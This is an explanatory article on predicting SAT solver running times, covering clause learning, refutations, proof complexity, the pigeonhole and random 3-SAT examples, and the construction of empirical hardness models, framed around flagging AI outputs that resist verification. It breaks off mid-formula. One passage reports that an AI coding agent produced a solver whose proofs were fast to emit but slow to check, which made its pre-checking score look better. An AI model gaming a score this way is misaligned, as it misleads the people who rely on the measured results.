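# Predicting how long a solver will take: empirical hardness models, and whether they could flag AI outputs that resist verification

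## Satisfiability, solvers and the cost of showing that something has no flaw

An empirical hardness model is a statistical model that uses quick measurements of a problem to predict how long a particular program will take to solve it. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* (Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) surveys more than a decade of work on such models for combinatorial auctions, integer programming, the travelling salesman problem and its main example, Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Running times on these problems vary widely, even among instances of the same size. Someone who knew beforehand that an instance would be slow could pick a different program, set aside the time, or decide not to start. People who check AI outputs would like a similar warning, since some outputs take far longer to check than others.

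### A formula with no solution

A SAT instance is a formula over variables that can each be true or false. Most solvers, the programs that decide such formulas, read it as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. If one exists, the formula is satisfiable; if none does, it is unsatisfiable. (The clause format costs little. The Tseitin translation introduces a fresh variable for each part of an arbitrary formula and yields a list of clauses that is satisfiable exactly when the original is, with a length proportional to the original's.)

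Two variables and four clauses are enough for an unsatisfiable formula:

(x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". There are only four assignments to try, and each makes one clause false.

| x | y | False clause |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | ¬x ∨ ¬y |
| true | false | ¬x ∨ y |
| false | true | x ∨ ¬y |
| false | false | x ∨ y |

Tables like this quickly become impractical, because n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and 300 variables already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The formula can also be shown to be unsatisfiable without a table. Whichever value y has, one of the first two clauses can hold only if x is true, so together they imply the one-literal clause x. The last two imply ¬x in the same way, and no assignment satisfies both x and ¬x. This argument uses a rule called resolution, which takes two clauses that contain a variable with opposite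 signs and derives a clause with everything else in them. A chain of these steps ending in a contradiction is called a refutation, and this one has three steps.

### How solvers search

The oldest method still in use is backtracking search, or DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. The solver picks a variable, gives it a value and works out the consequences. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true, so the solver sets it. This step is called unit propagation, and one decision can trigger a long series of such steps. If all of a clause's literals become false, the solver goes back to its latest decision and tries the other value. On the formula above, DPLL might set x to true. The third clause then forces y to be true, which makes the fourth clause false. If the solver sets x to false instead, the first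 clause forces y to be true, which makes the second clause false. Both branches fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In the worst case, the tree of branches doubles in size with every added variable.

DPLL keeps no record of why a branch failed, so it can run into the same conflict repeatedly in other parts of the tree. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the mid-1990s, fixes this. After a conflict, the solver traces which earlier assignments caused it, derives a new clause that forbids that combination, adds the clause to the formula, and jumps back past any decisions unrelated to the conflict. In the example, the failure of x = true yields the learned clause ¬x. This saves no work with only two variables, but on a large formula a single learned clause can rule out many branches that would all have failed for the same reason. CDCL solvers also restart often, dropping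 their assignments but keeping the learned clauses. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) reports that CDCL solved the program- and circuit-checking formulas of its day up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. It remains the core of nearly all modern solvers.

Local search starts from a complete assignment, usually a random one, counts the false clauses, and flips one variable at a time to reduce the count, with some random moves to get out of dead ends. It can find solutions very fast, and in the 1990s it did well on planning problems, but it cannot prove unsatisfiability. On the four-clause formula, every assignment leaves exactly one clause false, so local search flips x and y forever. It keeps no record of regions it has ruled out, so after a million fruitless flips a user can't tell whether there is no solution or the search just hasn't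 found one. DPLL and CDCL do finish on an unsatisfiable formula, given enough time. Each clause that a CDCL solver learns follows by resolution from earlier ones, so a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" produces a refutation.

### From programs to formulas

Most people who use SAT solvers want to answer a question outside logic, such as whether a program or a chip has a bug. To check a program, they write a formula that encodes how it behaves and requires that some input make it violate its specification. An assignment that satisfies the formula gives an input that triggers a bug, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists.

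In *The C Bounded Model Checker*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) run their tool CBMC on a C function for the absolute value of an integer, which returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. CBMC first reports success, but only because they haven't given it a property to check. When they turn on its built-in check for arithmetic overflow, CBMC produces a formula with 221 variables and 203 clauses, and a SAT solver finds a satisfying assignment in about four milliseconds. The assignment corresponds to the input −2,147,483,648, the most negative 32-bit signed integer, whose negation doesn't fit in 32 bits. The function is wrong only on this input, out of about four billion, so random testing would very likely miss the error.

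Engineers check in the same way that an optimised circuit still computes what the original did. They give each wire a variable and each gate a few clauses, feed both circuits the same inputs, and ask the solver for an input on which the outputs differ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits are equivalent.

A verdict of "no flaw" is relative to whatever specification someone wrote down, as the first CBMC run shows. It also depends on how far the tool unrolls loops. A formula has to be finite, so the tool unrolls each loop a fixed number of times. Kroening and colleagues give a program with a lock in which CBMC finds no violation when it unrolls the loop once, but finds one when it unrolls the loop twice. A careful tool therefore distinguishes three verdicts. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the guide to another such checker, a satisfiable formula means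 that the program violates its specification. An unsatisfiable formula means that the program is correct if the unrolling covers every loop completely; otherwise the verdict is "unknown".

### What it takes to check each answer

A certificate is evidence that lets others check an answer faster than they could find it. The certificate for "satisfiable" is a satisfying assignment. It has one bit per variable, and checking it takes a single pass through the formula.

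The certificate for "unsatisfiable" is a refutation, which can be much longer than the certificate for "satisfiable". The standard example is the Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. This is possible up to 7,824, and the certificate is a list of 7,824 colours, which fits in a kilobyte. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver in 2016 to show that it is impossible at 7,825. Fichte and colleagues put the length of such a proof at more than 200 terabytes, but that is the length of a refutation that a solver happened to produce, and a cleverer argument might be far shorter.

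Programs can check refutations like this one even though no human could read them. If a refutation passes the check, nobody has to trust the solver or whoever wrote it. This matters because solvers are intricate and have bugs. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had AI coding agents write a specialised solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. One solver dropped minus signs that fell at the edge of a memory buffer, so it was in effect solving a different formula, and the checker rejected its answer.

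Checking a certificate takes time polynomial in the combined size of the formula and the solver's output, as Green and colleagues note, so it can be slow when the output is long. They scored solvers by average running time, counting each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. Against the best of four competition-winning solvers for each family, the specialised solvers scored 12 times better on average before checking and 5 times better once the score included checking time. On one family, the specialised solver went from 917 times better to about 3.6 times worse, because the agent had found a quick way to produce proofs that were slow to check.

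Every practical user of a solver also sets a timeout, after which the run stops without an answer. The annual SAT Competition shows how often this matters. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports on 400 formulas, with limits of 5,000 seconds per formula for the solver and 45,000 seconds for the proof checker. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. The winning solver solved 327 formulas, of which 173 were satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable. The organisers listed the correct answer as unknown for 62 of the 400. The 2026 rules, set out in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, kept the 5,000-second limit and required certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. That year's winner solved 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that competed. The difference between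 the two totals doesn't measure progress or decline, because the organisers choose new formulas each year, partly for difficulty.

A timeout during a search for bugs is evidence of neither a flaw nor its absence. If the program is correct, the solver can finish only by completing a refutation.

### NP, coNP and the length of refutations

Complexity theory makes this asymmetry precise. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every instance whose answer is "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time. "Short" means that the certificate's length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the instance. SAT is in NP, with satisfying assignments as certificates. A problem is in the class coNP if every instance whose answer is "no" has such a certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is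 no.

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved independently in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP translates efficiently into SAT. The same translation turns every problem in coNP into the question of whether a formula is unsatisfiable. If some proof format with a polynomial-time checker gave every unsatisfiable formula a refutation of polynomial length, those refutations would be short certificates, and unsatisfiability would be in NP. Every other problem in coNP would then be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal.

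If NP ≠ coNP, then no proof format gives short refutations to every unsatisfiable formula. For any format and any polynomial p, there is an unsatisfiable formula of some length n whose shortest refutation in that format is longer than p(n). Most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, but it is a conjecture, and it implies P ≠ NP. For some formats, including resolution, mathematicians have proved without relying on this conjecture that specific unsatisfiable formulas have only long refutations.

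A solver that writes out its refutation needs at least as many steps as the refutation has, so a formula with only long refutations in a given format is slow for every solver that uses that format, however good its search. Satisfiable formulas have no such lower bound because their certificates are always short, though finding one may still take very long (if P ≠ NP, no algorithm finds them all in polynomial time). A lucky solver can stop at its first guess on a satisfiable formula, but on an unsatisfiable one it has to exclude every assignment, and luck only helps it find a shorter way to do so.

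SAT is still practical for checking real hardware and software. Leyton-Brown and colleagues point out that formulas from such work typically have hundreds of thousands of variables, and that solvers often settle them in seconds. The same solvers can get stuck on handcrafted formulas with only hundreds of variables. Fichte and colleagues report that they also fail on certain random and cryptographic formulas. The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have some "hidden structure" that solvers exploit without being explicitly programmed to. This is plausible but incomplete, because researchers have found structural measures that correlate with solver performance, but none that guarantees a CDCL solver will be fast on every formula that has the structure. Size is clearly a poor guide to solving time. Worst-case theory is no better for this purpose, since its bounds concern the hardest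 formula of each length and don't show whether a given formula is close to that hard.

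## What it means for a single instance to be hard

Complexity classes apply to whole problems, each with infinitely many instances. People who run solvers often call individual formulas hard, but this use of the word is surprisingly awkward to define.

For any single formula, some program solves it quickly, so calling a formula hard can't mean that no program does. If every existing solver times out on an unsatisfiable formula F, a new program could compare its input with a stored copy of F, print "unsatisfiable" if they match, and otherwise run an ordinary solver. This program is correct on every formula, and on F it needs only the time to read the input. Even if nobody knows which answer to store for a formula, one of the two possible answers is right, so a fast program for that formula exists. The same method works for any finite list of formulas.

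*Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991) calls this patching by finite tables the main difficulty in defining the hardness of single instances. Nancy Lynch had earlier worked around it with "complexity cores", infinite sets of instances where every correct program is slow on all but finitely many members. But those exceptions can be any finite set, so belonging to a core gives no information about whether a particular instance is hard. Four other definitions apply to single instances, but they differ on which ones are hard.

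### Time on one solver, or on the best of several

The simplest definition of an instance's hardness is relative to a particular solver. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) defines the hardness of an instance I for a solver S as the CPU time that S takes to solve I on a fixed reference machine. A lookup table that already stores the answer to I doesn't undermine this definition, because it counts as a different solver. The CPU time is easy to measure, at least up to the timeout, and it is what users waiting for an answer care about and what empirical hardness models predict. But it depends on S as much as on I, so a new version of S can change it.

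To get closer to a property of the instance, Fravel and colleagues take several solvers S₁, …, Sₖ and use the shortest of their times:

portfolio hardness of I = min over i of time(Sᵢ, I)

A formula's hardness score is the time taken by the fastest solver in a portfolio, so a formula that takes one solver 4,000 seconds and another 2 seconds scores 2. The portfolio for SAT has three members. MiniSat is a plain clause-learning solver. CaDiCaL is run after a tool that finds symmetries in the formula and adds clauses to exclude redundant copies of the same case. CryptoMiniSat can also reason about "exclusive or" constraints. A formula counts as hard only if it is slow for all three techniques, which is a much stronger test than being slow for three solvers that all work like MiniSat.

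A user can achieve this score in practice, to within a factor of k, by running all k solvers side by side and stopping when one finishes. Adding a solver to the portfolio can lower the score but never raise it. If the portfolio contained every correct program, it would include the lookup tables, and every formula would be easy. The definition therefore still depends on which solvers someone chose for the portfolio, and a formula counts as hard only if it is hard for all of them.

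### Charging for the table

Ko and colleagues allow the lookup table but count its length. Their definition starts with a yes-or-no problem A, such as SAT, and a time limit t that depends on the length of the input. It covers programs that always stop within the limit, answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and never give a wrong "yes" or "no" on any input. The instance complexity of x, written icᵗ(x : A), is the length of the shortest such program that gives a definite answer on x. The journal version of their paper is Orponen, Ko and colleagues (1994).

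Allowing a program to answer "don't know" lets it specialise in x and instances like it. If it could also give wrong answers on other instances, one of two tiny programs, "always print yes" or "always print no", would answer x correctly, whatever x is.

A lookup table for x has to contain x, or a description from which the program can rebuild x in time. The length of the shortest such description is the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x, Kᵗ(x). The instance complexity of x therefore exceeds Kᵗ(x) by at most a constant, provided its time limit is slightly longer. Ko and colleagues call an instance intrinsically hard when its instance complexity is close to Kᵗ(x), meaning that no fast program that covers x is much shorter than one that stores x as a special case.

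The definition fits with ordinary complexity theory, because a problem is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, a single constant bounds the instance complexity of all its instances. If a problem is in P, its polynomial-time algorithm is one program of fixed length that decides every instance. Conversely, if programs of at most c bits suffice for every instance, one program can decide the whole problem in polynomial time. There are only finitely many programs that short, so it can run all those that are never wrong and never exceed the time limit, and report any definite answer.

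If P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial time limit and every constant c, infinitely many SAT formulas need a program longer than c·log n bits, where n is the formula's length. If only finitely many did, an algorithm could decide SAT in polynomial time. There are only polynomially many programs of at most c·log n bits, so the algorithm could run them all on a given formula. If they disagreed, it would set one variable to true and then to false, and solve the two smaller formulas in the same way. Those two answers would determine the answer for the original formula and show that at least one program was wrong. The algorithm would discard that program, so there could be only polynomially many disagreements.

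Ko and colleagues also conjectured that every problem that can't be solved within a time limit t has infinitely many intrinsically hard instances. They proved a slightly weaker form for SAT, assuming that nondeterministic exponential time is more powerful than deterministic exponential time. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, later refuted the version without time limits by constructing an undecidable problem whose instance complexity is only logarithmic in the Kolmogorov complexity. Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, proved the conjecture for the complete problems of exponential time, with polynomial time limits. Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan, in *Hard Instances of Hard Problems*, showed that for nearly all problems in exponential time, nearly all instances have instance complexity about as high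 as possible.

Instance complexity gives a sound sense in which a single instance can be hard whatever the algorithm, but it is of little use for labelling actual formulas. Ko and colleagues left open whether it is computable, and the approximation they give takes exponential time. The measure also shifts by a constant with the choice of programming language, so it is informative for instances of growing length but means very little for one short formula. A low value means that a short, fast program exists, which doesn't help a user if nobody has found it.

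### The shortest refutation, and pigeons

For an unsatisfiable formula, one can instead measure hardness by the length of the shortest refutation in a fixed proof system. A lookup table can print "unsatisfiable" immediately, but printing a refutation takes at least as long as writing out the shortest one.

*Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) explains that a DPLL search on an unsatisfiable formula corresponds exactly to a tree-shaped resolution refutation. A basic CDCL run on such a formula yields a resolution refutation whose size is polynomial in the number of learned clauses. So both methods are slow on an unsatisfiable formula that has only long resolution refutations, however they choose variables or decide when to restart.

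A short resolution refutation makes a fast run possible but does not guarantee one. A CDCL solver that made perfect choices and never deleted a learned clause could match the shortest refutation up to a polynomial factor. Real solvers have to search for a refutation, and unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution refutation in time polynomial in the length of the shortest. Refutation length also does not apply to satisfiable formulas, which have no refutation.

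The standard example of a formula with only long resolution refutations is a false claim about pigeons. It states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Let xᵢⱼ mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. There are two kinds of clause:

- for each pigeon i: xᵢ₁ ∨ xᵢ₂ ∨ … ∨ xᵢₙ (pigeon i has a hole);
- for each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k: ¬xᵢⱼ ∨ ¬xₖⱼ (they don't both sit in hole j).

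With ten holes, the pigeonhole formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses, which is very small by industrial standards. *The intractability of resolution* (Haken, 1985) proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution refutations of these formulas. The length grows exponentially with the number of holes.

A later proof by Pavel Pudlák, which Nordström and de Rezende (2023) present in *Lecture 20*, treats the refutation as a cross-examination. A defendant claims that the pigeons fit. A prosecutor asks questions of the form "is pigeon i in hole j?", writes down the answers, and may cross some out. He follows an instruction book with one page for every set of notes he might have. He wins when his notes contain a direct contradiction, either two pigeons in one hole or a pigeon excluded from every hole.

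He can get such a book from any resolution refutation. He starts at the final contradiction and works backwards. At each step he asks about the variable that the resolution step eliminated and keeps only the notes that make the current clause false. The book needs at most two pages per clause, so a short refutation would mean a thin book.

The defendant can force every book to be long. Before the trial, she secretly places n/4 random pigeons in n/4 random holes, and she answers questions about those pigeons accordingly. For any other pigeon, she says "no" until the notes exclude half the holes, then privately picks a free hole for it. To win, the prosecutor must at some point have notes that, for each of n/4 pigeons, either record its hole or exclude at least half the holes. Any such set of notes is consistent with only an exponentially small share of her possible secret placements. The book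 has to work against all of these placements, so it needs exponentially many pages.

People find the claim absurd because they count, and resolution has no short way to express "these k pigeons need k holes". Another proof system, called cutting planes, does. It rewrites clauses as inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, and it may add inequalities, multiply them, and divide and round. For three pigeons and a hole j, the clauses give

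x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ ≤ 1, x₁ⱼ + x₃ⱼ ≤ 1, x₂ⱼ + x₃ⱼ ≤ 1.

Their sum is 2(x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + x₃ⱼ) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives 1.5 on the right, which rounds down to 1 because the left side is a whole number. So hole j holds at most one of the three pigeons. Similar steps extend this to all n + 1 pigeons, and summing over the n holes shows that at most n pigeons have a place. Summing the pigeon clauses shows that at least n + 1 do, so the proof reaches a contradiction in polynomially many steps.

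A symmetry argument also works. The pigeons are interchangeable and so are the holes, so if there is a solution, there is one with the last pigeon in the last hole. Remove both, and n pigeons remain for n − 1 holes. Repeating this leaves two pigeons and one hole. Haken notes that extended resolution, which also allows new variables to be introduced as abbreviations, has proofs of polynomial length too. Some solvers use preprocessing that goes beyond resolution, so his bound doesn't cover everything they do. But Buss and Nordström say that such bounds often imply hardness in practice too.

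Pigeonhole formulas are among the easiest formulas when measured by instance complexity. A short program can check whether its input is exactly the list of pigeon and hole clauses for some n, print "unsatisfiable" if so, and print "don't know" otherwise. The program is fast and never wrong, and its length is the same for every n.

| Measure | What has to be fixed first | Can one compute it? | Pigeonhole formulas |
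|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a named solver | Solver, settings, machine | Yes, up to the timeout | Hard for plain CDCL, easy for a solver that exploits the symmetry |
| Portfolio hardness | List of solvers | Yes, up to the timeout | Easy once one member exploits symmetry or counts |
| Instance complexity | Time limit, programming language | Not in practice | Easy |
| Shortest refutation | Proof system | Seldom exactly; proved lower bounds for some families | Exponential in resolution, polynomial in cutting planes |

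All four depend on a choice made beforehand. Even refutations depend on the proof system, and someone could define one that has "F is unsatisfiable" as an axiom, which is the lookup table again. Time on a named solver is the sensible choice for predicting how long a check will take, as long as nobody mistakes it for a property of the formula alone.

### Random formulas and the ratio 4.26

Pigeonhole formulas are hard for resolution because of a pattern that a different method can exploit. Random formulas have no such obvious pattern, but Buss and Nordström report that those with enough clauses per variable also almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. Researchers found the best-known predictor of hardness in random formulas.

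A random 3-SAT formula has c clauses, each containing three of v variables chosen at random, and each variable is negated with probability one half. Almost every formula is satisfiable when the ratio c/v is low, and almost none is when it is high. For a fixed v, the change happens around a ratio of 4.26, and it is more abrupt for larger v. That value comes from experiments. *Randomness and Structure* (Gomes and Walsh, 2006) gives proved lower and upper bounds of 3.42 and 4.51.

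A simple calculation overestimates the ratio of clauses to variables at which the transition occurs. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with v variables and c clauses has an expected 2ᵛ(7/8)ᶜ satisfying assignments. This number falls to 1 at a ratio of about 5.19, well above the real transition. The average is misleading because, as Gomes and Walsh point out, a few formulas have exponentially many solutions while many have none. With 400 variables and a ratio of 4.26, the average is about 2⁷² solutions per formula, yet roughly half the formulas have no solution.

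Running time peaks at about the same ratio. Leyton-Brown and colleagues plot the mean runtime of march_hi, one of the best solvers for such formulas, on instances with 400 variables and ratios from 3.26 to 5.26, and it peaks at the transition. They report that the peak and the transition coincide for every number of variables tested so far. The usual explanation is that a formula with few clauses has many solutions, so a solver soon finds one, while a formula with many clauses produces contradictions after a few decisions, so each branch is short. In between, solutions are rare or absent and the contradictions lie deep in the search tree.

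The ratio of clauses to variables predicts average hardness surprisingly well for a measure that ignores the solver, but it is a much weaker predictor for a single formula. At the phase transition, the runtimes of the solver march_hi differ by a factor of more than 100 even among formulas with the same size and ratio. They vary more among satisfiable formulas than among unsatisfiable ones. Models that use other features along with the ratio explain part of the remaining variation.

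The ratio is also informative only for formulas generated by this random process. If a 400-variable formula has a ratio of 4.26, adding 1,000 new variables, each with its own one-literal clause, lowers the ratio to 1.93 without making the formula any easier.

### Very hard formulas where most are easy

Even among randomly generated formulas, some of the worst cases lie far from the peak. In *The Hardest Random SAT Problems*, Gent and Walsh (1994) ran a simple DPLL solver on 100,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables at each of two ratios, 2 and 4.3. They counted branches, the leaves of the search tree.

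| Ratio | Share satisfiable | Median branches | Mean branches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 1 | 2.34 | 98,996 |
| 4.3 | 56.6% | 125 | 146 | 1,670 |

The worst formula in the easy region was nearly 60 times harder than the worst one near the transition. It was the only formula at ratio 2 that needed more than 1,000 branches, while 21 formulas at ratio 4.3 needed that many. Gent and Walsh call this evidence tentative.

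Their results are much stronger for a different random model, in which clauses vary in length. With 150 variables and 1,000 formulas at each ratio, the median peaked at 18 branches, at a ratio of 3.8. The worst formula at that ratio took 8,982 branches. At 2.6, where most formulas are satisfiable and easy, one formula took 981,018 branches and accounts for about 97% of the mean. Formulas that encode the three-colouring of random graphs showed the same pattern, with a worst case of 2,905,011 branches in the easy region and 4,139 where the median was highest. Earlier experimenters had noticed that a few huge values distort the mean, so they reported only medians, which hide these formulas.

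Gent and Walsh attribute the extreme cases to a "constraint gap". With few clauses, each guess triggers little unit propagation, so the solver has to make more guesses and search deeper before it reaches a contradiction or a solution. In the model with clauses of varying length, the number of forced assignments per guess was lowest at a ratio of 2.4, close to where the extreme cases appeared. If an early guess is wrong, the remaining formula can be only just unsatisfiable, and the solver has to refute it before it can change the guess, even though the full formula may have many solutions under a different guess.

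Gent and Walsh expected better algorithms to keep running into such formulas. Twelve years later, Gomes and Walsh attribute the difficulty to early branching mistakes and report that better heuristics, more propagation, smarter backtracking and restarts all reduce it greatly. Gent and Walsh's own data had already suggested this, since they found no strong evidence of the effect with GSAT, a local search program that never commits to an early guess. Many of these formulas may well be easy by the measure of portfolio hardness, and for a randomised solver the difficulty can disappear with a different random seed.

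## How an empirical hardness model is built

The method comes from work on auctions. In a combinatorial auction, people bid for bundles of goods, such as a take-off slot together with a landing slot. The auctioneer has to find the set of non-overlapping bids that brings in the most money. This problem, called winner determination, is NP-hard. CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, solved some of these auctions in a hundredth of a second and took up to 22 hours on others. Even among auctions with the same number of goods and bids, its running times often differed by several orders of magnitude. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham (2002), in *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems*, tried to predict which auctions would be slow. They measured 35 properties of each auction and used regression to find out how to combine them, because they had no single number that worked as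 well as the ratio of clauses to variables does for random 3-SAT.

Nudelman, Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues extended the method to SAT in 2004. They built models for three solvers on random 3-SAT, including a set of formulas that all had the same ratio of clauses to variables, so the ratio couldn't help predict runtime. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) is the most thorough treatment, covering 11 solvers and 35 sets of instances.

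### The procedure

Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham (2009), in *Empirical Hardness Models*, break the work into five steps.

1. Choose a solver. A compiled program is enough, because the method uses only its running times. The finished model applies to this solver alone.
2. Choose an instance distribution. It can be a collection of real instances or a random generator. For the auctions, the researchers used nine generators and drew each generator's settings at random from a range.
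3. Choose features. Each must be quick to compute, and computable from the instance itself without knowing where it came from.
4. Run the solver on many instances, and record the running time and the features of each.
5. Fit a function from features to running time on some of the instances, and test it on the rest. The auction study used 80% for training and 20% for testing.

The second step limits what the fifth can show. A good score on the held-out instances means the model works on new instances from the same source. It may also work on instances from elsewhere, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

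Generating instances of the same size took some care. A bid is pointless if another bid offers at least as much money for the same goods or a subset of them, and a quick preprocessing step deletes such bids. Some generators produced many of them, so two auctions that each started with 1,000 bids could differ greatly in size after preprocessing. Leyton-Brown and colleagues therefore kept generating bids until 1,000 remained after preprocessing. They ran CPLEX on 4,500 auctions with 256 goods and on about 4,000 of two other sizes, which took roughly three years of processor time.

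They then cut the 35 features to 25. The average number of goods per bid duplicated another feature exactly, and one of the others was zero on every auction. No automatic method produces a good initial list of features. The 2009 paper recommends brainstorming a long list and letting the fitting procedure discard what doesn't help.

### What the SAT features measure

Hutter and colleagues use 138 features for SAT. They first simplify each formula with a standard preprocessor, since most solvers do the same before they start searching.

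| Family | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 | Variables and clauses before and after simplification, and their ratio |
| Syntax | 19 | Balance of negated and plain literals, share of short clauses, closeness to an easy class of formulas |
| Graphs | 29 | How variables and clauses connect to one another |
| Linear-programming relaxation | 6 | The solution when variables may take fractional values |
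| Search-tree estimates | 2 | Depth at which contradictions appear, and estimated size of the tree |
| Unit propagation | 5 | Forced assignments after 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 decisions |
| Local search probes | 22 | Progress of two local search programs in two seconds each |
| Clause-learning probes | 18 | Number and length of clauses that a CDCL solver learns in two seconds |
| Survey propagation | 18 | Estimated chance that each variable is forced to be true, forced to be false, or free |
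| Timing | 12 | How long the other groups of features took to compute |

Formulas vary in size, but a regression needs the same number of inputs for each one, so most of the features are summary statistics. For example, a formula with a million variables has a million occurrence counts, one for each variable, but the feature list includes only their mean, minimum, maximum and a few similar numbers.

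The four-clause formula from the first section, (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y), is small enough for us to work out several of its features by hand. It has two clauses per variable. Each variable is perfectly balanced, appearing twice plain and twice negated. Three of the four clauses are Horn clauses, which contain at most one plain literal. Formulas made up only of Horn clauses are easy because unit propagation alone decides them, so the share of Horn clauses roughly measures how close a formula is to being easy. In the clause graph, an edge joins two clauses if some variable appears plain in one and negated in the other. All six pairs of clauses in this formula have an edge.

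The linear-programming relaxation drops the requirement that variables be true or false and lets each take any value from 0 to 1. A clause then becomes an inequality. For example, x ∨ ¬y becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1, which simplifies to x ≥ y. The four clauses of the example give:

x + y ≥ 1, x ≥ y, y ≥ x, x + y ≤ 1

The only solution is x = y = ½. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so this step takes little time compared with a long search. The features record how far the solution is from whole numbers. Here every variable is ½ away, the largest possible distance, so the relaxation doesn't help in choosing which value to try. If most variables come out at 0 or 1, the search may have much less left to do.

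Probing features come from running a solver on the instance for a short, fixed time and recording what happens. The probe can use a different solver from the one whose running time the model predicts. In their 2014 survey, Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that short runs of local search were among the best predictors of running time for march_hi, a tree-search solver, which is a little surprising because the two methods work so differently.

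### Knuth's estimate of a search tree

On an unsatisfiable formula, a DPLL solver has to visit every node of its search tree, so the size of the tree largely determines the running time. In *Estimating the efficiency of backtrack programs*, Knuth (1975) gave a simple way to estimate the size of such a tree from a few random walks.

Start at the root and go down to a leaf, choosing at random among the children of each node. Write b₁ for the number of children of the root, b₂ for the number of children of the next node, and so on. If every node at a given depth had as many children as the one on the walk, there would be b₁ nodes at depth 1, b₁b₂ at depth 2, and so on. The estimate adds these up:

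estimate = 1 + b₁ + b₁b₂ + b₁b₂b₃ + …

Real trees are less regular, but the estimate is still correct on average. The walk reaches a given node at depth d with probability 1/(b₁b₂…b_d), where the b's are the numbers of children of the node's ancestors, starting from the root. When it does, the estimate includes the term b₁b₂…b_d for that depth. The probability times the term is 1, so each node adds 1 to the average estimate, which therefore equals the number of nodes.

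Suppose the root of a tree has two children. One is a leaf, and the other has two children, one a leaf and one with two leaves as children, so the tree has seven nodes. Since every node that isn't a leaf has two children, a walk that ends at depth d gives an estimate of 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 nodes.

| Walk ends at depth | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 7 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 15 |

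The average is 3/2 + 7/4 + 15/4 = 7, the correct size. But half of all walks give 3, and the average reaches 7 only because a quarter of them give 15. This becomes a serious problem in larger lopsided trees. Suppose a tree has one huge subtree ten levels down, and every wrong turn on the way there ends immediately. Only one walk in 1,024 enters the subtree, so a hundred walks will probably all miss it, and their average will be far too low.

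For a SAT solver, a walk means setting variables to random values, with unit propagation after each one, until a contradiction appears. The estimate works best for unsatisfiable formulas, because the solver can stop early on a satisfiable one. Results in the 2014 survey support this for random 3-SAT. Leyton-Brown and colleagues built separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and Knuth's estimate alone predicted running times well on the unsatisfiable ones. On the satisfiable ones, the best single feature was the average number of clauses that short runs of local search satisfied.

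### Logarithms and weights

The regression predicts the base-10 logarithm of the running time because running times vary enormously. On this scale, 1 second becomes 0 and 1,000 seconds becomes 3. A model that predicts 100 seconds for a 1-second run is off by 99 seconds. A model that predicts 10,000 seconds for a 9,000-second run is off by 1,000 seconds, although its prediction is much better for most purposes. On the log scale, the errors are 2 and about 0.05.

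The usual measure of a model's accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE) on this scale:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

Here yᵢ is the log running time of test instance i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and n is the number of test instances. A model that is wrong by a factor of 10 every time has an RMSE of 1.0.

A model that predicts the logarithm of runtime tends to underestimate the average runtime. Suppose two instances have the same features, but one takes 1 second to solve and the other takes 10,000. The best prediction on the log scale is 2, or 100 seconds, whereas the average time is about 5,000 seconds. Someone who adds up such predictions to estimate the total time for a large batch of runs will tend to set aside too little.

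The simplest model is a weighted sum of features, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p, with one feature fixed at 1 to provide a constant term. The other features are usually rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ordinary linear regression picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights and minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + ε Σⱼ wⱼ²

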